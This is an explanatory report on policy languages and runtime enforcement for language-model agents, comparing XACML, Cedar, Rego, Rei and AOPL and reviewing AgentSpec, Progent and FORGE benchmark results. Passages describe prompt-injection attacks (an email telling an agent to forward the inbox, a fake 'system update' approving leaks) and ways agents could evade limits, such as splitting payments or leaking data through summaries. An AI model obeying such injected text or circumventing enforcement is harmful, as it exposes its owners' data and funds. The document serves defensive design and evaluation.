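ODRL has no waiver as a distinct kind of rule, though a constraint can limit a duty. Each policy can specify that permissions override prohibitions, that prohibitions override permissions, or that a conflict voids the whole policy. The standard specifies no way to enforce a duty or track it over its lifetime, as Joshi and colleagues note. Implementers have to build that themselves. Eclipse EDC, for example, has its own engine for ODRL-based data-sharing policies.

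### What the program has to add

| | In the policy | Left to the surrounding program |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | the permission; an obligation that the enforcement point must accept | what the obligation means, when to perform it, any later tracking |
| Rego | the permission; a record of the duty and its time limit | reading the record, performing or assigning the duty, watching the clock |
| Cedar | the permission; a label | finding the label and everything else about the duty |
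| ODRL | the permission; the duty, its recipient and the consequence of neglect | the engine, the evidence of discharge, starting the consequence |

The next table compares the languages more broadly. "Yes" means the language has a construct for the purpose. Other entries describe how an author can get a similar result.

| | XACML | Rego | Cedar | ODRL | KAoS | Rei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
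| Permission | yes | author's own rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Prohibition | yes | author's own rule | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Duty | yes, for the enforcement point | returned data | annotation | yes | yes | yes |
| Waiver | condition on the duty | condition on the duty | second permission without the annotation | constraint on the duty | yes | yes |
| Duty tracking | no | no | no | no | optional monitor | no, but AgenticRei adds it |
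| Named exceptions | nested policies | author's own rule | `unless` clause in the ban | constraint on the ban | ranked policies | yes |
| Class reasoning | classes supplied as attributes | lookup in supplied data | supplied hierarchy | action hierarchy and collections | ontology | ontology |

### Which gaps are real?

Named exceptions are mostly a matter of convenience. For any request, the answer is yes or no, and a language can calculate it if it can test the relevant facts and has "and", "or" and "not". An action under a ban with *n* exceptions is allowed when

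permission ∧ (¬ban ∨ exception₁ ∨ … ∨ exceptionₙ)

In Cedar, the exceptions go into the ban's `unless` clause. Rei's named exceptions are easier to maintain, but the agent gets the same verdict.

Most waivers are also a convenience, because a condition in the rule can stop the duty from arising. To cancel a duty that is already pending, however, software needs a record of that duty.

These engines can't track duties because they only respond to queries, so another program has to store each duty and monitor its deadline. Rei has the same limitation. AgenticRei adds a separate component to track duties, and a firm could connect much the same component to XACML or Rego.

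**Ordinary access-control languages have no standard way to express what a duty means.** In Rei, an obligation and a permission can both refer to the same action, `FileReportAction`, so software could detect that the payments agent has a duty to file reports but no permission to do so. In the Cedar policy, the duty is just the text `notify-security`. An analysis tool cannot determine from this text that the duty requires sending a message, so it cannot detect a conflict with another policy that forbids the agent to send messages. XACML and Rego have the same problem unless the firm adopts its own convention and writes a tool to interpret it. Rei also lacks a tool for this check, but its policies contain the information that such a tool would need.

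XACML and Cedar have no direct way to express duties that don't arise from an access request, such as "When the bank rejects a payment, tell the clerk." As a workaround, a program could present the rejection to the engine as if it were a request and read the duty from the answer. Rego handles such duties easily because its input can describe any event.

Ontologies also allow some inferences that a supplied hierarchy doesn't. An OWL reasoner can infer that a record that combines a patient's identity with a diagnosis is PHI, even if nobody has put it in that class. But AgenticRei's health example uses only declared subclasses, which Cedar can follow too.

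The claim by Joshi and colleagues is therefore wrong about XACML, misleading about Rego, and close to right about duties in Cedar. They can fairly claim that Rei puts all four kinds of policy in one vocabulary, so a firm with many duties and waivers has less to invent.

### The case for a simpler language

Speed is a weak reason to choose an ordinary access-control language for an agent. A program can run Cedar or OPA as a library, which avoids the time AgenticRei spends on communication, but this saves only a few milliseconds. A language model often takes seconds to generate its next action. Joshi and colleagues don't report timing AgenticRei against any other engine.

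Automated analysis is a stronger reason. Cedar's designers left out loops and other features that make programs hard to analyse, so that a solver can compare two sets of policies across every possible request. The solver can therefore check the strict condition for delegated updates, which is that an edit allows nothing the old policies refused. Rei has no such analysis, so for permissions Cedar may be closer to safe delegated updates than AgenticRei, although Cedar's solver can't check duties written in annotations.

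XACML supports more limited analysis. Its functions have fixed data types, so before any agent acts, software can detect when a policy compares a date with a name.

Cedar is also easier to review. Anyone who sees a `forbid` knows that no other policy can override it, whereas understanding a Rei prohibition requires looking elsewhere for priorities. Older or more conventional languages aren't necessarily simpler, though. OASIS's rule about physicians and patients takes 76 lines of XML to express one English sentence.

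Cedar or Rego, with a short program to track duties, is probably enough for the small firm, whose agent has a handful of permissions and one or two duties. Rei or KAoS becomes more attractive when several authorities issue duties and waive those issued by others, because the tracking program would otherwise have to become a policy language itself.

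## Should an agent reason about its policies or only be stopped by them?

A Cedar or XACML engine checks an action that the agent has already chosen, so the agent doesn't need access to the rules. This can go wrong when the blocked action comes late in a task. Suppose the small firm's agent is moving the office to a new internet provider. It cancels the old contract, orders the new service and then tries to pay the deposit, but the firm forbids payments to unregistered suppliers. The enforcement point correctly blocks the payment, and the office loses its internet connection. An agent given this rule in advance could have registered the provider before cancelling the old contract.

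### Gates and fines

Researchers who study multi-agent systems use *regimentation* for designs that make it impossible to break a rule, and *enforcement* for designs in which the agent can break the rule and the system responds with a sanction. The second term is confusing because an enforcement point that blocks tool calls is a form of regimentation.

*Normative Multi-Agent Programs and Their Logics*, by Dastani, Grossi and colleagues, describes a short program that uses both fines and blocked actions to enforce the rules of a simulated underground station. A passenger who enters the platform without a ticket commits a violation, and the program charges a fine of 10 euros. The program also prevents passengers from boarding the train without a ticket. Before each action, it works out the resulting state and refuses the action if that state carries a special mark. The fine works only if the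 system can detect people without tickets.

A system can't regiment every rule, meaning make it impossible to break. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of returning a library book within two weeks, because the system can't force a borrower to bring it back. They also describe a method in which the system allows an action, checks it later and undoes it if it broke a rule. This works for a database update but not for an email, because the system can't unsend it.

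Grossi and colleagues say sanctions should be neither too low nor too high, because an agent that has already incurred a very high one has no reason to avoid further violations. A fine affects a program's choices only if the program counts fines as a cost.

### How AOPL checks a plan

To plan with its rules, an agent needs software that works out which of them apply at each step. Michael Gelfond and Jorge Lobo's Authorization and Obligation Policy Language (AOPL), published in 2008, makes this possible. An AOPL policy accompanies a description of the agent's world, which states when each action is possible and what it changes. Inclezan (2023), in *An ASP Framework for the Refinement of Authorization and Obligation Policies*, matches AOPL's rules to the usual four kinds:

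| Conclusion of the rule | Kind of policy |
|---|---|
| permitted(*e*) | permission |
| ¬permitted(*e*) | prohibition |
| obl(*e*) | obligation |
| ¬obl(*e*) | waiver |

AOPL can also express a refrain policy, obl(¬*e*), which is a duty not to act. It doesn't equate this duty with a prohibition unless the policy's author adds rules to do so.

Each rule is either *strict*, with no exceptions, or *defeasible*, meaning that it normally holds but another rule can override it. One of Gelfond and Lobo's examples says that a military officer may not command a mission they authorized, but a colonel may. A translation turns the rules into a logic program, and a solver then looks for the program's "answer sets", which are consistent sets of conclusions that the rules support. For a colonel who authorized the mission, the result depends on how the author wrote the two rules:

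- If both rules are strict, they contradict each other and there is no answer set.
- If both are defeasible, there are two answer sets, one that permits the colonel to command and one that forbids it.
- If both are defeasible and the author ranks the colonel's rule higher, there is one answer set, and the colonel may command.

"Strict" doesn't mean that the agent is unable to break the rule. An agent can break rules of either type.

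An action is *strongly compliant* with the permissions and prohibitions if the policy explicitly permits it, and *weakly compliant* if the policy doesn't forbid it. Requiring strong compliance therefore has the same effect as a tyrannical default. Compliance with obligations has only one form, in which the agent does everything the policy requires at that moment and nothing the policy requires it to refrain from.

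These definitions cover compliance only at a single moment, but a plan extends over many steps. *APIA* (2021), which describes an agent architecture built on AOPL, notes that the language doesn't define compliance with obligations over a sequence of steps or compare how well two sequences comply. The simplest extension is to require every step to comply, but then an agent with four hours to fulfil a duty is in breach at the first step where it does something else. To avoid this, the policy's author would have to write the duty so that it arises only at the last step before the deadline.

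### Putting a price on a breach

An agent may have no plan that both reaches its goal and complies with every rule. In earlier work, Harders and Inclezan gave agents a "Risky" mode for emergencies, in which they look for the shortest plan and ignore policies. A self-driving car in this mode treats driving past pedestrians on a crossing as no worse than exceeding a speed limit.

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* introduces AOPL-P, which lets an author attach a penalty to each prohibition or obligation. In its traffic example, exceeding the limit costs 1 to 3 points depending on the speed, and entering a "Do not enter" road costs 3. The planner adds up the penalties for every rule broken at every step:

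total penalty = Σ (penalty for each breach at each step)

It also adds up the time each plan takes. An "emergency" agent minimizes time first and uses penalties only to choose between equally fast plans, while a "non-emergency" agent minimizes penalties first. On one journey, the emergency agent took 30 time units and incurred 15 penalty points for entering a forbidden road and breaking the speed limit on all four stretches. The non-emergency agent took 67 units, stopped for a school bus and broke no rules.

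The size of the penalties doesn't affect either choice. The first agent would accept 1,000 penalty points to save one unit of time, and the second would accept any delay to avoid a single point. Penalty sizes matter more in another mode the paper suggests, in which the agent minimizes its penalty within a time limit.

Suppose the small firm's agent discovers a forged payment that will leave the bank in 20 minutes, and no enforcement point stands in its way. It has three plans:

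| Plan | Time | Rule broken | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner to call the bank | 45 minutes | none | 0 |
| Email the bank | 5 minutes | agents may not write to the bank | 3 or 10 |
| Freeze all outgoing payments | 2 minutes | agents may not change payment settings | 6 |

The plan it chooses depends on its mode and on the penalty for emailing the bank:

| Mode | If the email costs 3 | If the email costs 10 |
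|---|---|---|
| Lowest penalty first | ask the owner | ask the owner |
| Shortest time first | freeze payments | freeze payments |
| Lowest penalty within 20 minutes | email the bank | freeze payments |

So raising the penalty for one breach can make the agent more likely to commit another. Doubling every penalty would not change its behaviour, because only the penalties' relative sizes matter.

It is easy to set the relative sizes of penalties badly. Merhout and Inclezan (2026), in *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, use penalties to schedule nurses. An understaffed shift adds 5 points plus 1 for each missing nurse, while overriding a nurse's preference adds 3. They gave understaffing the larger penalty because it is a greater threat to the hospital's work. But one missing nurse adds 6 points and three overridden preferences add 9, so if those are the only options,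 the planner leaves the shift understaffed.

### Limits on the choice

*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* adds a hard limit for rules that protect people. Driving on when pedestrians are crossing carries a 50-point penalty, and the planner rejects any plan with a penalty that high. In a test with pedestrians on a crossing along the route, the emergency agent stopped for them, but the older Risky agent drove on.

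The emergency agent also approached that crossing at 85 mph on a road with a 25 mph limit. The hard limit covers only failing to stop, so speeding towards the crossing counted as ordinary speeding. A planner can weigh only the harms that its designers have quantified, and this one scored 65 mph no better than 85 mph, because every speed above 55 mph takes the same time and every speed at least 20 mph over the limit carries a 3-point penalty.

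The planner is also fairly slow. Even after improvements, it took about 3 to 6 seconds to plan a drive around a town with 14 locations. A language model may take as long to choose an action, but the planner's delay grows with the number of options it considers.

### Should an agent be able to break a rule?

The main argument for allowing breaches is that nobody can foresee every exception. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a driver who must speed in an emergency, which regimentation would prevent. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot guide dog whose user tells it to cross on a green light. The robot detects a car running the red light and moves the other way.

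They distinguish four types of intentional violation, each with its own response:

| Type | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | a driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | sanction |
| Justified exception | the taxi speeds because its passenger needs urgent medical care | no sanction |
| Civil disobedience | activists openly post banned images to get the ban changed | sanction, and record it as a reason to review the rule |
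| Trolling | a rich owner has a car speed to show that fines don't matter | sanction, but ignore it when reviewing rules |

This classification depends partly on the reasons the agent gives. A language model can produce a plausible reason for almost anything, so whoever reviews a violation should check the reason against other evidence, such as the passenger's hospital record. Slavkovik and colleagues developed their proposal by analysing examples and haven't tested it on working agents.

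Penalties can also help people understand an agent's choices. When asked why it made a choice, Merhout and Inclezan's program works out what would have happened otherwise and reports any penalty that the choice avoided. A policymaker can also simulate people with agents that weigh penalties, to find rules that many people would choose to break.

However, an agent that can break rules in an emergency gives attackers a reason to fake emergencies. If the agent decides for itself when the emergency mode applies, a forged email about a dying customer might be enough to make it allow forbidden actions. In AOPL-P, the agent's controller sets the mode, which is safer if the controller isn't relying on the same email.

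An agent's judgement is also harder to predict than a block. The 50-point limit works only if the planner runs correctly and recognizes the pedestrians, whereas an enforcement point in the brakes wouldn't depend on the planner. A firm can sensibly let its agent weigh breaches that are easy to reverse, such as missing an internal deadline, and block those that aren't, such as sending out customer records. For the forged payment, the firm could add a policy exception that lets the agent freeze a single payment for an hour.

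### A supervisor for a game-playing agent

Reinforcement-learning agents learn from rewards, and a forbidden action may earn a reward. In the arcade game Pac-Man, a player who eats a power pellet can then eat the frightened ghosts for extra points, so an agent trained only on the score learns to eat ghosts.

In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues built a "normative supervisor" that adds rules to a trained agent. It works in three steps:

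1. The supervisor expresses the rules and the current state of the game in defeasible deontic logic, which, like AOPL, allows exceptions.
2. A theorem prover determines which of the possible moves comply.
3. The supervisor removes the other moves, and the agent makes the remaining move that it values most.

The rules stay outside the trained agent, so somebody can change them without training it again.

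*Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (2023) compares the supervisor with a version based on answer sets. The agent trained on 250 games and then played 1,000 under supervision. In "vegan" Pac-Man it may not eat any ghost, and in "vegetarian" Pac-Man it may not eat the blue one. A further rule forbids the agent to stand still where a ghost could walk into it. It can still end up eating a ghost, presumably because the supervisor controls its moves but not the ghosts'.

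Sometimes no move complies with the policies. If frightened ghosts approach from both ends of a corridor and Pac-Man is not allowed to stand still, the filter removes every move. In a 2022 article, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues include such situations among those their approach should handle. A plain filter can't handle them because the agent still has to act. The supervisor needs to rank breaches and allow the least bad one, much as AOPL-P does.

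Filtering moves doesn't change the agent's learned preferences, so it may keep heading for ghosts that it isn't allowed to eat. *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) therefore also uses the supervisor during training. It tests this in a miniature Pac-Man game with one ghost, which earns an extra 200 points if eaten. The basic rule requires Pac-Man to be "benevolent" without mentioning ghosts, and further rules define what breaks this duty.

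Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, train agents to minimize penalties for violations instead of maximizing rewards for compliance. This matters for duties that arise from a breach, such as apologising for a late payment. If an agent loses 1 point for paying late and earns 2 for apologising, it gains by paying late and apologising. If it instead loses 2 more points for not apologising, its best choice is to pay on time.

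### Rules written into the prompt

A language model can read rules in plain English, so a developer can state a policy by adding a sentence to its instructions. This is much easier than writing the policy in AOPL, but it doesn't give the same assurance. An AOPL-P planner calculates which rules a plan breaks, whereas Joshi and colleagues warn that a language model may misread a rule.

Even a high rate of compliance can leave a firm exposed. Suppose a model obeys the ban on sending out customer records in 99 percent of the cases where the ban matters. If the cases are independent, the chance that it gets through 200 of them without a breach is

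0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

The firm would then have an 87 percent chance of at least one leak. An attacker can raise that chance by rewording a request until it works.

### Telling a blocked agent why

The two designs work well together. An enforcement point still blocks a forbidden action if the agent misunderstands the rule, and an agent that understands the rule can usually avoid the block or recover from it.

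Suppose the accountant asks for the June invoices, and the agent tries to send a spreadsheet that also contains customers' addresses. If the agent receives only the word "denied", it may give up or send the same file again. AgenticRei instead returns a structured message about the violation. If the message includes the rule that customer addresses must stay inside the firm, the agent can delete that column and send the rest. The enforcement point then checks the new file as it did the first, which is essential because an agent that knows the rule could also try renaming the column instead of deleting it.

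Obligations depend even more on the agent's knowledge, since an agent can't deliberately perform a duty it doesn't know about. Ideally, the agent should learn of the duty before it takes the action that creates it, so that it can check that it will be able to comply.

The firm could also let the agent submit its whole plan for checking before it starts. In the internet provider example, the decision point would have found the forbidden deposit while the old contract was still running. The enforcement point would still have to check each call.

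### Rules that reveal secrets

Some rules contain information that the firm wants to protect. An agent given the rule "Do not tell staff about the sale of the Leeds office" learns about the sale, and so does anyone who can get the agent to repeat its instructions.

A refusal can also reveal a secret, even without an explanation. Suppose the firm forbids its agent to open the files of employees who are under investigation. A manager could find out who they are by asking for every employee's file and seeing which requests the agent refuses. To prevent this, the firm would have to treat all the files alike, for example by sending every request for a file to the personnel department.

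An agent that knows a limit can evade it more easily. If payments over £500 need approval, for example, the agent could split a £900 invoice into two payments of £450. Hiding the limit is a weak defence, because the agent can discover it by trying different amounts. Limiting the total paid to each supplier in a week is a better one.

When a rule has to stay secret, the decision point can withhold it and send the agent only its next step, such as "Ask the owner about this request." The agent can still continue with the task, although it can't plan around the block in advance. An agent has to know its duties in order to perform them, but the reasons for them can often stay secret. If the owner suspects one supplier of fraud, the agent only needs to know that it must send her that supplier's invoices before paying them.

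## How well do enforced policies work on language-model agents?

An enforcement point can stop a forbidden tool call only if its rules cover that call, and it may also stop useful calls. Since 2025, researchers have measured both effects by running language-model agents on the same tasks with and without enforced policies. They often report the *attack success rate*, which is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and *utility*, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes.

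### AgentSpec: rules for risky moments

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language for rules with three parts. A trigger names an event, a check lists conditions (predicates) that must all hold, and an enforcement action states what happens next. For example:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so the software asks the user before the agent transfers money to anyone outside the family. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action, or have a language model re-examine the plan.

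Wang and colleagues tested the language on three agents. The first wrote and ran code in response to 750 risky prompts, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk. They report that their rules intercepted over 90 percent of unsafe code. Across all 25 categories, the agent tried to run code 422 times and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 percent. The share is 91 percent without two categories in which the agent's code didn't contain the intended flaw. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm. All the prompts were risky, so this test can't show how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

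The second agent controlled a household robot. Without rules, it carried out up to 79 percent of dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop, depending on the category. With rules, it carried out none, but the share of safe tasks it completed fell from 58.6 to 54.3 percent. The pouring rule lets the robot pour only onto things listed as safe to get wet, such as houseplants.

The third agent drove a simulated car through eight scenarios in which it had previously broken traffic laws or got stuck. With the rules enforced, it passed every run. One rule increases the car's following distance when another vehicle is within 10 metres. Wang and colleagues report that the rules add milliseconds of delay.

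AgentSpec's code rules were written from descriptions of the risks in the test, and its driving rules came from the project that supplied the scenarios. The results therefore show that AgentSpec can express suitable rules for known risks, but a firm would also have to foresee its risks.

### Progent: permissions that change during a task

An agent needs permission to send emails if its task is to reply to one, but not if its task is to summarise them. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore has a language model write a new policy for each task. The policy's rules allow or forbid tool calls according to the tool's name and arguments. Prohibitions take precedence over permissions, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers.

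In one example, a user asks an agent to do whatever Alice's to-do email says. The first policy permits only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. The policy-writing model proposes permissions to read emails and post to Slack, and later narrows the Slack permission to the user's own account. One of the messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outside address.

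The policy-writing model might fall for this and propose a permission to send email. Progent therefore passes every proposed change to a solver, which compares the calls allowed by the old policy *P* with those allowed by the new policy *P′*. If

Allowed(*P′*) ⊆ Allowed(*P*)

the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise it needs approval. This is the strict condition for delegated updates, applied to a policy that changes within a single task. In the tests, only 6 percent of updates needed approval.

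Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office work, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9 to 1.0 percent. On ASB, which covers ten other kinds of agent, the rate fell from 70.3 to 3.9 percent. Utility stayed about the same on both. Most of the attacks that still worked on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of legitimate tools, and hand-written rules reduced the rate to zero.

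Shi and colleagues measured the 1.0 percent rate with Progent set to approve every expansion automatically, which they meant to represent a careless user. The solver's comparison therefore couldn't block anything, so the low rate came from the model's ability to write sensible policies and from the software that enforced them. The rate was 2.5 percent when the initial policy stayed unchanged throughout the task, and zero when a careful person reviewed the policies. Three kinds of attack aimed at the policy-writing model raised the rate only slightly.

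Progent's benefit also depends on the agent's model. With Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8 percent of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without protection, and 0.5 percent succeeded with Progent. Shi and colleagues don't report the added delay, but Progent queries a model before the task and again after tool calls, which must take longer than checking fixed rules.

### A forbidden flow made of permitted steps

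Progent's final policy in the Slack example restricts who receives the message but not what it contains. This is harmless when the recipient is the user. But an agent that may both read confidential files and write to outsiders can leak a file through calls that are each permitted. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) argues that many of the violations organisations worry about have this form, and that a policy therefore has to consider the steps that led to an action. The paper is conceptual and has no experiments.

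Suppose the small firm's accountant emails to ask which customers pay late. The agent may read the customer file and may write to the accountant, but the firm doesn't want customer information to leave. Five events follow:

1. The accountant's email arrives.
2. The agent asks to read `customers.csv`.
3. The file tool returns the contents.
4. The agent writes a three-sentence summary.
5. The agent asks to email the summary to the accountant.

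Checks on tool calls can fail to stop an agent from emailing a summary of a file that it may read but not share. The check on the email tool receives a permitted recipient and a few sentences of text, with no attachment. If the summary doesn't repeat any line of the file, a search for copied records finds nothing. Checking the read request doesn't help either, because the agent needs the file for other work. The enforcement point can't check the summary as the agent writes it, because writing it isn't a tool call.

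Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, built a system that can catch this. The project, based at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, first called the system PCAS and now calls it FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results as points in a graph, and draws an arrow from each event to any later event that it may have influenced. Policy authors write rules about the graph in Datalog, the language from which Rego descends. The firm's rule could be:

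```
Confidential(e) :- CustomerRecord(e).
Confidential(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Confidential(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Confidential(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". Event 3 is confidential because it contains customer records. Event 4 depends on event 3, so the second line makes it confidential too, and then does the same for event 5. Event 5 would also send something outside, so FORGE blocks it. The second line can apply any number of times, so rewriting the summary or passing it to another agent doesn't remove the confidential label, as long as FORGE records each step.

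The example that Palumbo and colleagues use has a further condition. Their "toxic flow" rule blocks an outgoing email only if both sensitive data and untrusted material influenced it. If the firm treats incoming email as untrusted, the rules give these results:

| Case | Check on the email call alone | Firm's confidentiality rule | Toxic-flow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The accountant's email asks for the summary | allowed | blocked | blocked |
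| The owner asks the agent to send the summary | allowed | blocked | allowed |
| The accountant's email asks for the public price list | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| The owner asks the agent to send a holiday greeting, after it has read the customer file for another job in the same conversation | allowed | blocked | allowed |

The last row is a false alarm. FORGE can't observe which parts of a conversation a model used, so it records each new message as depending on everything the model received. Once the model has read the customer file, FORGE therefore treats every later message in that conversation as confidential. The owner can avoid this by starting a new conversation for the greeting.

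A graph is still more precise than a chronological list of events. Suppose the post agent reads the customer file at 10:00 and the calendar agent moves a supplier's meeting at 10:01, which involves emailing the supplier. Applied to the list, a rule that bans outside emails after any such read would block the calendar agent. In the graph, an arrow connects the two events only if the agents have exchanged something.

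FORGE's guarantee depends on complete records. If an agent saves the summary through a channel that FORGE doesn't monitor and another agent reads it there, the graph lacks the arrow and the rule doesn't apply.

### What FORGE's tests found

Palumbo and colleagues first tested a situation much like the accountant's. They asked an agent built on GPT-4.1-mini to summarise a document and email the summary. The document contained a fake "system update" claiming that the head of security had approved sending secret merger plans to an outside auditor. An agent with only a written instruction not to leak data sent the plans in all five trials. When FORGE enforced the toxic-flow rule or either of two versions of a military-style clearance policy, none of the agents leaked the plans, and all completed a legitimate email task. The average time rose from 5.3 seconds to between 7.6 and 11.1 seconds. Five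 trials are too few to estimate a leak rate, but they show that the software applied the rules when an agent tried to break them.

In a medical research system with several GPT-4.1 agents, the policy required approval before an agent queried drug labels from the FDA, the American medicines regulator. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without enforcement and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. Enforcement raised the average time from 59.4 to 67.3 seconds because blocked agents had to get approval and try again. Blocked agents received instructions to keep calling the registration tool until it approved them, so the result shows that agents can follow a procedure after a refusal but is not evidence of meaningful supervision.

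A third test used τ²-Bench, in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline and a shop under hundreds of lines of company rules. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview attempted 164 tasks four times each, with and without FORGE. All three models had the rules in their instructions. Adding enforcement raised the average success rate from 74.7 to 81.5 percent on the airline tasks and from 86.3 to 87.4 percent on the shop tasks.

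The airline gain came mostly from GPT-5.2, which rose from 63.0 to 77.5 percent, while Gemini fell from 82.5 to 81.0. On airline tasks where FORGE blocked at least one of a model's calls, that model's success rate averaged 38.6 percent without enforcement and 69.7 percent with it. A likely reason is that a refusal with an explanation lets an agent correct a mistake, such as adding a bag the customer didn't ask for, before it changes the booking.

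These scores measure completed tasks, and an agent can complete a task while breaking a rule. Palumbo and colleagues checked the shop trials run without enforcement and found 17 in which the agent looked up products before verifying the customer's identity. The benchmark gave full marks to 13 of them.

With 32 agents running at once, the median rule check took less than a millisecond. Most of the delay that enforcement adds comes from the steps an agent takes after a refusal.

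### The cost in legitimate work

Palumbo and colleagues also ran GPT-4o on AgentDojo with several kinds of protection. In the results below, the software repeated the user's request to the agent after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less successful.

| Added protection | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
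| none | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| a list of tools chosen for each task | 73.4% | 69.5% | 3.1% | 6.4 s |
| information-flow rules | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

The information-flow rules, which come from the FIDES system, forbid consequential actions once untrusted material has entered the agent's context. An email assistant reads such material constantly, so these rules block much of its work. The provenance rules instead check where the details of each action came from. For example, an agent that has read an untrusted document may still send an email if the user supplied the address.

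For some requests, checking where a value came from is not enough. If a user says "Delete the largest file," every file name comes from a directory listing, so the source doesn't show whether the agent chose the right one. FORGE works out which file is the largest and compares it with the agent's choice. Even with such rules, the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks than it did with no added protection.

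The tool list is a serious competitor. Compared with it, the provenance rules stop 2.2 more attacks per 100 but lose 10.9 more ordinary tasks per 100, and 5.7 more per 100 when there is an attack. Suppose a successful attack costs *L*, a failed task costs *c*, and one task in 100 contains an attack. If the benchmark's rates carried over, the provenance rules would be worth using when

0.01 × (0.022*L* − 0.057*c*) > 0.99 × 0.109*c*

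which gives *L* > 493*c*, roughly. If a failed task costs the firm £5 of someone's time, a successful attack would have to cost about £2,500. An agent that can pay large invoices could easily exceed that, while one that only books meeting rooms probably wouldn't.

AgentDojo scores aren't a sound basis for ranking Progent and FORGE, because the two tests differed. Both used the same version of GPT-4o, yet 39.9 percent of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent in Progent's test and 25.2 percent in FORGE's, before the repeated request. Progent's test also left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different hotel. In FORGE's test, a similar hotel attack accounted for every remaining success in the last two rows of the table, once Palumbo and colleagues discounted attempts that FORGE had blocked. That attack succeeds when the agent recommends the attacker's hotel in its reply,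 and an enforcement point on tool calls doesn't check replies.

### Errors in turning prose into rules

Most firms write their policies in prose, so somebody has to translate them into rules that software can enforce. If the translation is wrong, the software will enforce the wrong rule just as reliably.

Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write AgentSpec rules. For the code agent, o1 was given examples of risky cases, and its rules caught 87 percent of the risky cases it hadn't seen. For the driving agent, o1 had no such examples, and its rules prevented violations in five of the eight scenarios. For the robot, Wang and colleagues report a precision of 95.6 percent and a recall of 71.0 percent, so the rules were usually right when they flagged a danger but missed 29 percent of dangers. Elsewhere they give 95.6 percent as the share of risky cases that the rules caught, which would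 mean the rules missed only 4.4 percent.

Palumbo and colleagues studied translation errors more closely, using the airline's policy. Their method splits the prose into numbered requirements and links each one to at least one rule. A model that hasn't seen the original wording then describes each rule in English, so that the description can be compared with the original. Finally, the method revises the rules until their verdicts match those of a language model on decisions recorded from earlier runs.

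They repeated the translation five times and tested each version on three new tasks, with five trials per task. A hand-written policy succeeded in all 15 trials. The five translated versions succeeded in 14, 15, 15, 13 and 10 trials, although each had matched the model's verdicts on the recorded decisions.

Seven of the eight failures were cancellations that the rules wrongly blocked. Under the airline's policy, a customer's reason for cancelling matters only if they are relying on travel insurance to cancel. A business-class customer, for example, can cancel for any reason. Some translated policies required an acceptable reason from everyone, and others required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation.

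The recorded decisions couldn't expose this error because they included three attempted cancellations, all of which the model had judged to be violations. A rule that banned every cancellation would have matched those verdicts. A firm that tests a translated policy therefore needs examples of actions that should go ahead, including ones that rely on each exception. It also helps if a person supplies the verdicts. Palumbo and colleagues used the same model to translate the policy and to judge the decisions, so it could make the same mistake in both tasks.

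*PolicyLLM* (2026) describes a system that turns an organisation's written policies into decision graphs, checks them with a solver and applies them to a model's answers. On a test of policy compliance, it had the highest recall (0.72) and precision (0.77) of ten methods. If these terms have their usual meaning, it missed more than a quarter of what it should have found, and almost a quarter of what it reported was wrong. The solver can check whether rules contradict each other, but not whether they match what the compliance team meant.

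### Where a model still makes the decision

Some systems described as enforcing policies still rely on a language model to judge compliance. Palumbo and colleagues describe Policy-as-Prompt (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) as putting the policy in a prompt, and they regard its enforcement as best-effort. ShieldAgent (2025) derives logical rules from policy documents and applies them to a record of the agent's actions. It uses code to establish some of the facts for these rules and a language model to establish others.

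| System | Source of the rules | What decides when the agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | people or a model | code, unless a rule refers the decision to the user or a model |
| Progent | a model for each task, plus fixed rules from people | code |
| FORGE | people or a model | code, but a rule can ask a model to judge a text |
| ShieldAgent | policy documents | logical rules, with some facts supplied by a model |
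| PolicyLLM | an organisation's prose policies | decision graphs applied to the model's answers |
| Policy-as-Prompt | policies placed in a prompt | a model |

Palumbo and colleagues classify ShieldAgent as deterministic. This is true of its logic, but the logic gives a wrong verdict if the model supplies a wrong fact.

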